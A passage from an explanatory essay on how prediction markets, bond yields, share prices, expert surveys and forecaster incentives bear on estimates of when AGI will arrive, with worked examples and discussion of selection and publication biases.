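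Locked-up money is a minor problem for Kalshi customers who earn interest on it. The value of money has a larger effect in the table, but *k* should be fairly close to 1 for this contract because an announcement does not by itself make anyone rich or unemployed. The value of money would matter far more for a contract on the Singularity.

### Thin trading

Few people bet on AGI, which makes each price less reliable. The magazine Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, who judged only 6,797 of them potentially useful to anyone but bettors. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, volume made no statistically significant difference. AGI contracts run for months or years and attract very little money, so they belong to the group in which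 lower volume goes with lower accuracy.

Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which attracted an average of $8,000 each, are a reason for caution about market prices. According to Asterisk, a week before the Omicron variant hit, traders put the chance that Germany's cases would exceed 35,000 in one week of December 2021 at 3%. The contract resolved Yes. One miss at 3% proves little, but these markets had several big misses.

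A small market can still react quickly when there is something definite to learn. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a contract on the resignation of John Poindexter, a Pentagon official. Its price jumped to about 80 within minutes of the first reports from insiders, hours before the news was widely known. An AGI contract might react as quickly if somebody leaked a draft announcement. The price would then be informative for the last few days before the announcement, but such a leak cannot help traders judge the chances for 2030.

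Thin trading doesn't consistently raise or lower the price, but it makes manipulation cheap. Normally, when someone pushes a price away from what other traders believe, those traders can profit by pushing it back. Within the range created by locked-up money, they can't. If everyone in the nine-year example believes the probability is 60%, a manipulator could move the price from 45 to 70 cents and nobody would have a reason to trade against her.

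Traders also have to consider whether a contract will settle correctly. Polymarket lets holders of the UMA token vote on disputes, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes an attempt to exploit this in a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. A group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office, then flooded the voters with calls to settle the contract as Yes. The column calls this the system's only real failure. Even a small risk of a wrong settlement makes a contract on an unlikely outcome worth more and one on a likely outcome worth less, which adds to the long-shot bias.

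Near-identical contracts can therefore trade at different prices on the two exchanges, and the gap can last because traders have little to gain from closing it. In December 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement during 2026. If each exchange supplied one end of that range, a trader could have bought Yes on one for 11 cents and No on the other for 85 cents. She would have paid 96 cents to receive a dollar a year later, a return of about 4% before fees, which is roughly what a savings account pays. If her Yes was on Kalshi, she could also have lost both bets over an ambiguous statement by an OpenAI executive that met only Polymarket's looser rule.

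### Who does the betting

A market is a useful check on AI-safety groups and technology companies only if its traders come from different circles, but AGI markets draw partly on the same ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is one of the best-known advocates of prediction markets, and he acknowledges on the blog that his advocacy helped make today's exchanges possible. He also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. The Asterisk analysis was written by someone who built Google's current internal prediction market, then joined Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasters. In January 2024 FutureSearch began entering its AI systems in a play-money market, where they outperformed most human traders, so some market participants may be language models.

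The traders may still be right. People who follow AI closely are the most likely to be interested in an AGI contract, and they ought to be better at forecasting AI. But their errors are likely to be in the same direction, because they read the same blogs and argue with the same people.

A market with many traders can be less accurate than its size suggests, because the traders' errors may be correlated. If *n* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *c*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent forecasters. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI had 504 traders in June 2026. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, their average would be about as accurate as that of five independent forecasters. For any positive correlation, adding traders cannot raise this equivalent number above 1/*c*.

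Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are different methods, but the people using them read one another's work. A trader who buys Yes after reading a new forecast from a model of computing power has not added a second piece of evidence. This weakens an argument in the RAND report, where Sarma and colleagues note that all three methods have moved towards earlier dates and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal.

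Outsiders could correct the price by betting against it. In June, a sceptic could have bought No on Polymarket for 88 cents and, if OpenAI made no announcement, collected a dollar at the end of the year, a return of nearly 14% in about seven months. Either few sceptics were watching the market or few were certain enough to bet.

### What interest rates imply

The bond market is a more independent benchmark because it is enormous and most of its investors have no connection with AI research. They do not bet on AGI directly, but a standard argument in economics links their expectations about growth to the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

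Consider a woman who expects her spending to grow at a rate *g*. If she lends a dollar for a year at rate *r*, she gets back *e^r* dollars. She values each of them less than a dollar today for two reasons. She is impatient, which reduces its value by a factor *e^(−ρ)*, where *ρ* is her rate of time preference. She will also be richer, which reduces it by a factor *e^(−γg)*, where *γ* (her risk aversion) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she spends more. She is indifferent between lending and spending when *e^r* × *e^(−ρ)* × *e^(−γg)* = 1, which gives

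*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

If people expect to be much richer, they want to spend some of that money now. They save less and borrow more until the interest rate rises enough to stop them. A risk of extinction also raises the interest rate, like an increase in *ρ*, because people have less reason to save for years they may not live to see.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as technology that either raises global growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to what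 rich countries have had, while growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%.

Earlier economists had often found only a weak link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those economists measured expected inflation, usually by extrapolating from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-adjusted bonds, along with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real rates are higher when people expect more growth. They also found that higher long-term rates tend to precede higher growth. Their data contain no example of growth anywhere near 30%, so the argument assumes that the relationship they found at ordinary growth rates also holds at much higher ones.

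In March 2026, rates were still far below 31%. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range, and he thought central banks' fight against inflation had probably caused most of the rise. He concluded that investors are less confident than people in San Francisco that a transformation is imminent.

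This is good evidence against near-certainty but weaker evidence against a substantial chance, because the 31% figure assumes that investors are sure. A bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years and costs 55 cents today yields 2%. If investors see a 50% chance that AI will by then have either made everyone vastly richer or killed them, they will pay only about 28 cents for the bond, because a dollar in those futures is worth almost nothing to them (*k* is close to zero). Its yield then rises to 4.4%, far below 31%.

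The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the chance of such a transformation within 30 years from Halperin's figure of 2.75% for the 30-year rate. The implied chance is about 20% if the rate would be 2% without AI, 40% if it would be 1%, and 7% if it would be 2.5%. Economists do not know the rate without AI precisely enough to choose between these estimates. They can be more confident that a 2.75% rate does not reflect a very high chance, since an 80% chance would put the rate at 7.6% if it would be 2% without AI.

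Bonds that mature sooner are more useful for testing forecasts of early dates. A 50% chance of a complete transformation within ten years would raise a ten-year real rate from 2% to more than 9%, which would be obvious. Bond prices therefore conflict with the view that there is a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2036.

They do not conflict in the same way with AGI by 2030. Metaculus users expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If growth jumped to that rate as soon as AGI arrived, people would be only about 23% richer after five years than with 3% growth. Under log utility, *k* would be about 0.8, and the effect on long-term rates would be modest. The Metaculus forecast for AGI and bond investors' expectations for growth could therefore both be right.

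### Objections to the interest-rate test

Several economists doubt that AGI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. Someone with ten times her present income may have little use for ten times as much furniture, but she would still pay a great deal for a new drug that kept her alive for another twenty years. Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods keep extra money valuable, people have no reason to save less, so faster growth would not change the real interest rate. An expectation of human extinction would still raise it.

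If AI makes some futures much richer and others poorer, people may save more to protect themselves against the poor ones, which would lower *r*. With normally distributed growth rates, the formula becomes *r* = *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*V*, where *V* is the variance of growth. A large enough variance can cancel the effect of higher average growth on *r*.

The strongest objection to inferring AGI expectations from interest rates is that the effect of AI on rates depends on who benefits. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca models an economy of unequal households in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer and so want to save.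 In his 2025 model, by contrast, expectations of AI raise interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Because reasonable-looking assumptions about who benefits can produce either result, a low interest rate is not enough to tell whether investors expect AGI.

Investors who expect AGI might also fail to move rates for a practical reason. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but she makes money only once other investors agree with her. If they do so just before AGI arrives, she will have waited years for a profit that comes when money may matter least to her.

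### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on wars, budgets and central banks as well as AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at US government bonds around the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The paper's first version used releases from 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

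Bond yields fell around the release of new models, although the simple theory implies that they should rise if investors treat new models as a sign of faster growth. The average decline exceeded a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, which may reflect leaks or early access for outside testers.

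Other news could have caused this, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days on either side of each date, changes as large as those around the real dates were unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). With 30 days on either side, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

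They then split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later afterward. Yields fell around the 17 releases followed by an earlier date, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when they left out any single release, and when they controlled for economic surprises and market volatility. When they left out two or three releases, yields still fell, but the drop was sometimes no longer significant.

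That is fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but it is much harder to say what they have learned from it. In the simplest model, with a risk aversion of 2, the average release lowered either the growth investors expect by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance they assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI persuaded investors to expect 1.5 points less growth each year, and Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations.

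Maresca's unequal economy is one of them. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and because they save much of what they gain, they buy more bonds. A third is that AI-driven growth would improve the American government's finances and so make its bonds safer, as Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an article in the newsletter The Two Cents. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the same dates, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

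*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or license, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If yields responded only to the speed of progress, both kinds of release should move them in the same direction. The opposite movements fit better with an effect that depends on whether a few companies or the whole economy will collect the gains.

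Even this evidence depends partly on the forecasting crowd, because Metaculus users' reactions determined which releases counted as good news. The question used to classify the releases may also be too narrow. On a separate Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around the 13 releases classified as disappointing, which may be why yields did not rise around them.

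### Share prices

Share prices seem a more obvious place to look for expectations about AI, but they are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits and also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits. In a simple model without risk, the price of the whole stock market is its annual dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Substituting the earlier formula for *r* gives

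price / dividend = 1 / (*ρ* + (*γ* − 1)*g*).

If *γ* is 1, growth cancels out and the market's valuation does not change. If *γ* is 2 and *ρ* is 1%, raising growth from 1% to 3% cuts the price from 50 times the dividend to 25 times. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices, so a forecaster who sees prices fall cannot tell whether investors have become more or less convinced that AGI is near.

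In February 2026, Citrini published a widely read essay, written as if from June 2028, in which companies had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Shares fell at about the same time, and some observers blamed the essay. If they were right, investors sold because AI seemed *more* powerful than they had thought.

Andrews and Farboodi also ran their test on shares. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around model releases, except briefly early in the window, whichever way the Metaculus forecast changed. Nvidia sells chips to several of the leading laboratories, so its share price should be unusually sensitive to AI news. But its profits depend on how many chips those laboratories buy, and they could buy many without ever building AGI.

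## What expert surveys say, and who gets asked

A survey avoids many of the problems with market prices. Respondents have no money locked up for years, and they don't have to consider what a dollar will be worth after AGI. But they earn nothing for being right, and the results depend on whom the organisers invite, who replies and the wording of the questions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and drew 738 replies. The wider sample probably made little difference, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two venues held much the same opinions as the full sample.

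AI Impacts collected the newest survey answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) has a recent date, but Müller and Bostrom collected its survey answers in 2012 and 2013.

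The table shows the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50% in each round.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then shifted earlier by 13 years in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

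Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. On average, researchers expected them only one year earlier in the 2023 survey, and they expected 11 of the 32 later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates could not come much earlier. Even so, one year in ten is a proportionally smaller change than the fall in the HLMI forecast from 37 years to 24. The researchers had apparently changed their minds about more distant progress, perhaps about how quickly everything else would follow the next few steps. The general mood may also affect a distant date more than a near one.

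The 2024 answers are now two years old, and there is little to replace them. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. That puts the median answer around 2029, well before 2042. But the poll was small, and it defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to meet than a definition that covers every task. Just over half of the researchers said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

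### After human-level AI

AI Impacts also asked about a scenario close to Good's intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

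The same researchers were more cautious about dates. Their median answers gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If the probability rises evenly between those points, it reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI. Counting from 2047, that gives roughly 2071 for superintelligence, although adding medians this way is only a rough guide.

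Metaculus users expect a much shorter delay of 28 months, even though they start counting from weakly general AI, which is far less capable than HLMI. The surveyed researchers therefore disagree with them about both when human-level AI will arrive and the pace of progress afterward, and the disagreement about pace matters more for forecasting the Singularity.

### How the format moves the date

Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the years in which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. These are two ways of asking for the same belief, but the answers from respondents who gave years centred on a 50% chance by about 2040, 17 years away, while the answers from those who gave probabilities centred on about 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both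 sets of answers.

Changing the format therefore moved the date by as much as the gap between 2047 and the current Metaculus median. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

They also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolating at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, reasonably close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation of labour. That is some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously than the automation date, though each researcher was judging only one area of AI.

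The organisers' choices also affect the forecast after the answers come in. They must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 60%, 60%, 55%, 5% and 5%. The average is 37%, so the combined 50% date falls after 2045, even though three of the five think HLMI is more likely than not by then.

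Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always reaches 100% eventually, so their method treats every respondent as certain that HLMI will arrive. The question also told respondents to assume that no major disruption stops science. Respondents who think a war or a ban might prevent HLMI altogether therefore can't include that in their answers.

### Who replies

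Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey responded, and 10% responded in 2024. Low response rates are normal for surveys this large, and they don't bias the results if respondents hold similar views to those who didn't reply.

AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by paying respondents, sending many reminders and telling them only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so people with a cause to promote probably did not dominate the results.

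AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also compares researchers who replied with those who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the forecast date earlier. Women were 66% as likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

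The most persuasive check concerns extinction risk rather than arrival dates. AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was the same as the median for all respondents. This is good evidence about the extinction estimates but weaker evidence about dates, because someone can have strong opinions about when AGI will arrive without worrying about it.

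A larger problem may be that AI Impacts finds people to invite through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample contains too few researchers from those companies. Including more of them might bring the forecast date forward. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

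### A panel that predicts its own vote

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel instead of inviting everyone who has published. It started the panel in 2025 with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members, about 6% of all the experts, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

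Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the panel's AGI question. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

The experts' median moves from 2050 to about 2057 if we count the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The superforecasters' median moves from 2047 to the mid-2050s if their probabilities are spread out in a similar way. Both adjusted medians are approximate, partly because the panellist who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year.

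The institute asks about a vote so that it can score the answers, since people may still disagree decades from now about whether AGI exists. But this means panellists have to forecast how their colleagues will vote as well as how the technology will develop, just as traders in an announcement contract have to forecast what a company will announce. Panellists with different views about AGI can therefore give the same answer. Someone who is 75% sure of AGI by 2100, certain that the panel would recognise it and 20% sure that the panel would otherwise declare it by mistake should answer 80%. So should someone who is 84% sure of AGI, 95% sure that the panel would recognise it and certain that the panel wouldn't declare it by mistake.

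The wording probably makes the dates somewhat late, because the forecast is for the year when a majority of experts agree that a system meets the definition, and they might take years to agree. The institute also planned in 2025 to run the panel only through 2028, so somebody would have to reassemble it to settle a question about 2050.

In an earlier survey question, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability.

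Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% to vote for it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is therefore 24% (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10). That is her best answer if the institute scores her by squared error, but her best answer is 10% if it uses absolute error. Neither answer is her own 20% forecast, which is what readers want to know, and few people would work this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

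The institute corrected its report, but nobody can tell which question each panellist had in mind. The AGI question in Wave 8 is better because it asks for the probability of a single event, a majority.

In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these increases reflect real changes of mind, but they are small for nine months in which AI improved so quickly.

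### Comparing the definitions before the dates

The forecasts of researchers, panellists and platform users cover different amounts of work.

| Forecast | Work the AI must do | Who decides | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI, December 2024 | Every task, including physical ones | Nobody, since it concerns feasibility | 2042 |
| Expert panel, AGI, spring 2026 | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A majority of the panel | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
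| Metaculus, general AI, July 2026 | Four tests, one involving a robot | The site, after a public demonstration | November 2030 |

HLMI is the hardest of these to achieve, so it should have the latest date. Metaculus's earlier date fits, because a system could pass four tests long before it could do every task. The panel's date doesn't fit, because it is at least eight years later than the researchers' date for HLMI, even though the panel's definition of AGI requires no physical work and allows failure at a tenth of the tasks.

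Some of the panel's delay could come from the vote, or from the requirement that the system be on sale at a reasonable price, but those requirements would have to add a lot of time to offset the need for robots that can do every physical job. More probably, the two groups have different expectations, or the survey formats produced different answers. Although wording changes the dates a great deal, it cannot explain them alone.

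The comparison with Metaculus also changes when the forecasts come from the same period. Grace and colleagues record a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023, when researchers said 2047, and of 2031 in 2025, shortly after researchers said 2042. Those gaps are 8 and 11 years. Comparing the researchers' 2047 with today's Metaculus forecast gives a gap of about 16 years, but much of that reflects the age of the survey.

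### Do experts predict differently from everyone else?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of human-level AI and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If so, researchers would have no special knowledge of the subject, and there would be little reason to survey them rather than anyone else.

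The finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. She explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column labelled "expert authority". The column recorded how someone made a prediction, and the label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The data had 62 predictions with that label and 33 without, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the original paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

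The two groups were similar partly because five forecasters, including Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was classed as a non-expert, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert.

AI Impacts had already sorted the same data by occupation, separating researchers who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. It took each statement to give the first year in which the person thought human-level AI was more likely than not. The table combines the medians from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, for statements made since 2000, with shares that Armstrong recalculated for Grace's correction.

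| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

Forecasts from the two kinds of researcher differ by 18 years, and those from researchers and outsiders differ by much more, but the samples are very small. The outsiders' median depends on the middle two of six statements, and the six statements span at least twelve years.

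### Optimists join the field

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. Suppose five equally well-informed students expect human-level AI in 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080, and the right answer is 2060. If the three with the earliest dates go into AI, the average forecast within the field is 2050, ten years too early, while the two who choose other careers average 2075. This happens even though nobody has exaggerated and the five students are right on average.

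AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers' forecasts are probably too early, and AGI researchers' forecasts more so, because optimists are more likely to enter these fields. Suppose the correct forecast is 2060 and only the most optimistic student, who says 2040, goes into AI. The field's forecast is then 20 years early, while the outsiders' average of 2065 is only five years late. The smaller and more optimistic the group that enters a field, the more of its disagreement with outsiders comes from its own error. The paper treats the difference between the groups' forecasts as an upper limit on the bias, which is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers.

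The same differences would appear if researchers knew more. Someone who works on AGI may have seen evidence that it is close, while an outsider may be thinking of a chatbot they tried once. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the AGI researchers' median will have been right and everyone else's far too late. AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation, so its evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that published forecasts are too early by "roughly decades".

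Expertise doesn't easily explain the AGI researchers' early dates, because futurists gave dates just as early and need not have technical training. The two groups more obviously share an enthusiasm about the future, but six statements are too few to settle the question.

The expert panel, by contrast, gives little evidence that forecasts differ between groups of experts. In the panel's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between groups, on questions where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Only 32 of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were no more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were no more optimistic. But everyone on the panel knows enough about AI to be invited, so the results can't show how panellists differ from people who never took an interest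 in AI.

Surveyed researchers give later dates than the forecasting crowds, and selection among the forecasters could explain the gap. AI Impacts writes to researchers and pays them to answer, whereas people on Metaculus or Kalshi seek out an AGI question because it interests them. If people interested in AGI tend to give earlier dates, the platforms may have a stronger selection effect than the surveys do. Selection among the researchers cannot explain the gap, because it should make their dates too early, and correcting for it would move them even further from the Metaculus median.

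### Within the forecaster's lifetime

A more cynical explanation for early dates is that people predict the Singularity within their lifetimes because they hope to see it. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to predict it would happen near the end of their own lives. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and the writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law.

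Some famous forecasts set dates that the forecaster could plausibly live to see. Good's forecast ran to the end of the twentieth century, when he was 84. Vinge's range of dates ran from the year he turned 61 to the year he would have turned 86. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, although he would have to reach 97 to see his Singularity.

A few selected examples are weak evidence for the law, and the wider data do not support it. More than a fifth of the predictions in Armstrong's recalculation were for more than 75 years ahead, which is beyond the life expectancy of any adult. Nearly a quarter of those by AI researchers outside AGI were that distant. The law also implies that young forecasters give later dates than old ones, because they have longer to live. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. This test depends on ages,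 so their misreading of the "expert authority" column does not affect it.

In the data, forecasters tend to prefer dates 10 to 25 years away, especially AGI researchers and futurists. Anyone under about 60 can reasonably expect to live that long, so this habit would make it look as though people were choosing dates within their lifetimes. The range is convenient for a public forecast because it is close enough to interest an audience and too far away for anyone to check soon.

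The surveyed researchers have only recently reached that range. They put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. If they habitually said 20 years, both figures would be close to 20.

### The predictions that get published

Collections of public statements should give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do, even if every statement is sincere. A researcher who expects AGI in ten years has a reason to write an article about it, and an editor has a reason to print it. A colleague who expects no major change for eighty years is less likely to write one, but can still give that view when a survey asks for it.

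The evidence suggests that publication has a moderate effect on the median forecast. AI researchers outside AGI gave a median of 2051 in their public statements since 2000, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave 2061. The definitions differ, so publication cannot explain the whole ten-year gap. AI Impacts estimated that publication moves the median by less than a decade.

The choice of whom to ask affects warnings about AI as well as forecast dates. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 10%,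 for a broader question that also counted a permanent and severe loss of human power.

Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and many worked on safety. They may know more than the average researcher, but someone who saw only the interviews would overestimate how worried researchers in general are.

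The best historical comparison is a survey that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported in *Nature* in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or more than 50.

Most of Michie's respondents chose 50 years or more, which put human-level AI in the 2020s at the earliest. They did not share the forecast of Herbert Simon, another pioneer, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The period is notorious for overconfidence largely because of statements like his.

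## How incentives and missions could shift published dates

Selection can skew a set of forecasts even when every forecaster is sincere. Incentives can also lead people to publish a different date from the one they believe. Economists have studied this mainly among professional forecasters of growth, interest rates and exchange rates, and much of what they found applies to AGI forecasts.

### Publicity and reputation

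Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model forecasters whose employers pay them for accuracy and also for publicity. Errors reduce a forecaster's pay in proportion to their square. If she is exactly right, her firm wins publicity worth *P*, which it shares with every other firm that made the same forecast. Everyone agrees on the probability *f*(*x*) of each outcome *x* and on the mean outcome *μ*, and *n*(*x*) people forecast *x*. Her expected pay for forecasting *x* is then

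constant − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*),

where *s* and *b* measure how much her employer values accuracy and publicity.

Forecasters who share the same beliefs will all publish the mean if they are rewarded only for accuracy. If they are rewarded only for publicity, they will leave crowded forecasts for neglected ones until the number forecasting each outcome is proportional to its probability. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, a 35% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 25% chance of arriving later. If they seek only publicity, 40 will publish a date before 2030, 35 a date in the 2030s and 25 a later one. Readers will see a divided field even though all 100 forecasters agree on the probabilities.

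This kind of publicity doesn't by itself make dates early on average, though it does spread them out. With AGI, however, a forecaster who gets a distant date right has to wait decades for the fame, which makes it worth less. If all 100 forecasters think 2030 and 2050 equally likely and discount future fame by 5% a year, being right about 2050 is worth only 38% as much to them as being right about 2030. About 73 would therefore publish 2030 and 27 would publish 2050, making the published dates too early on average even if the forecasters' beliefs were unbiased.

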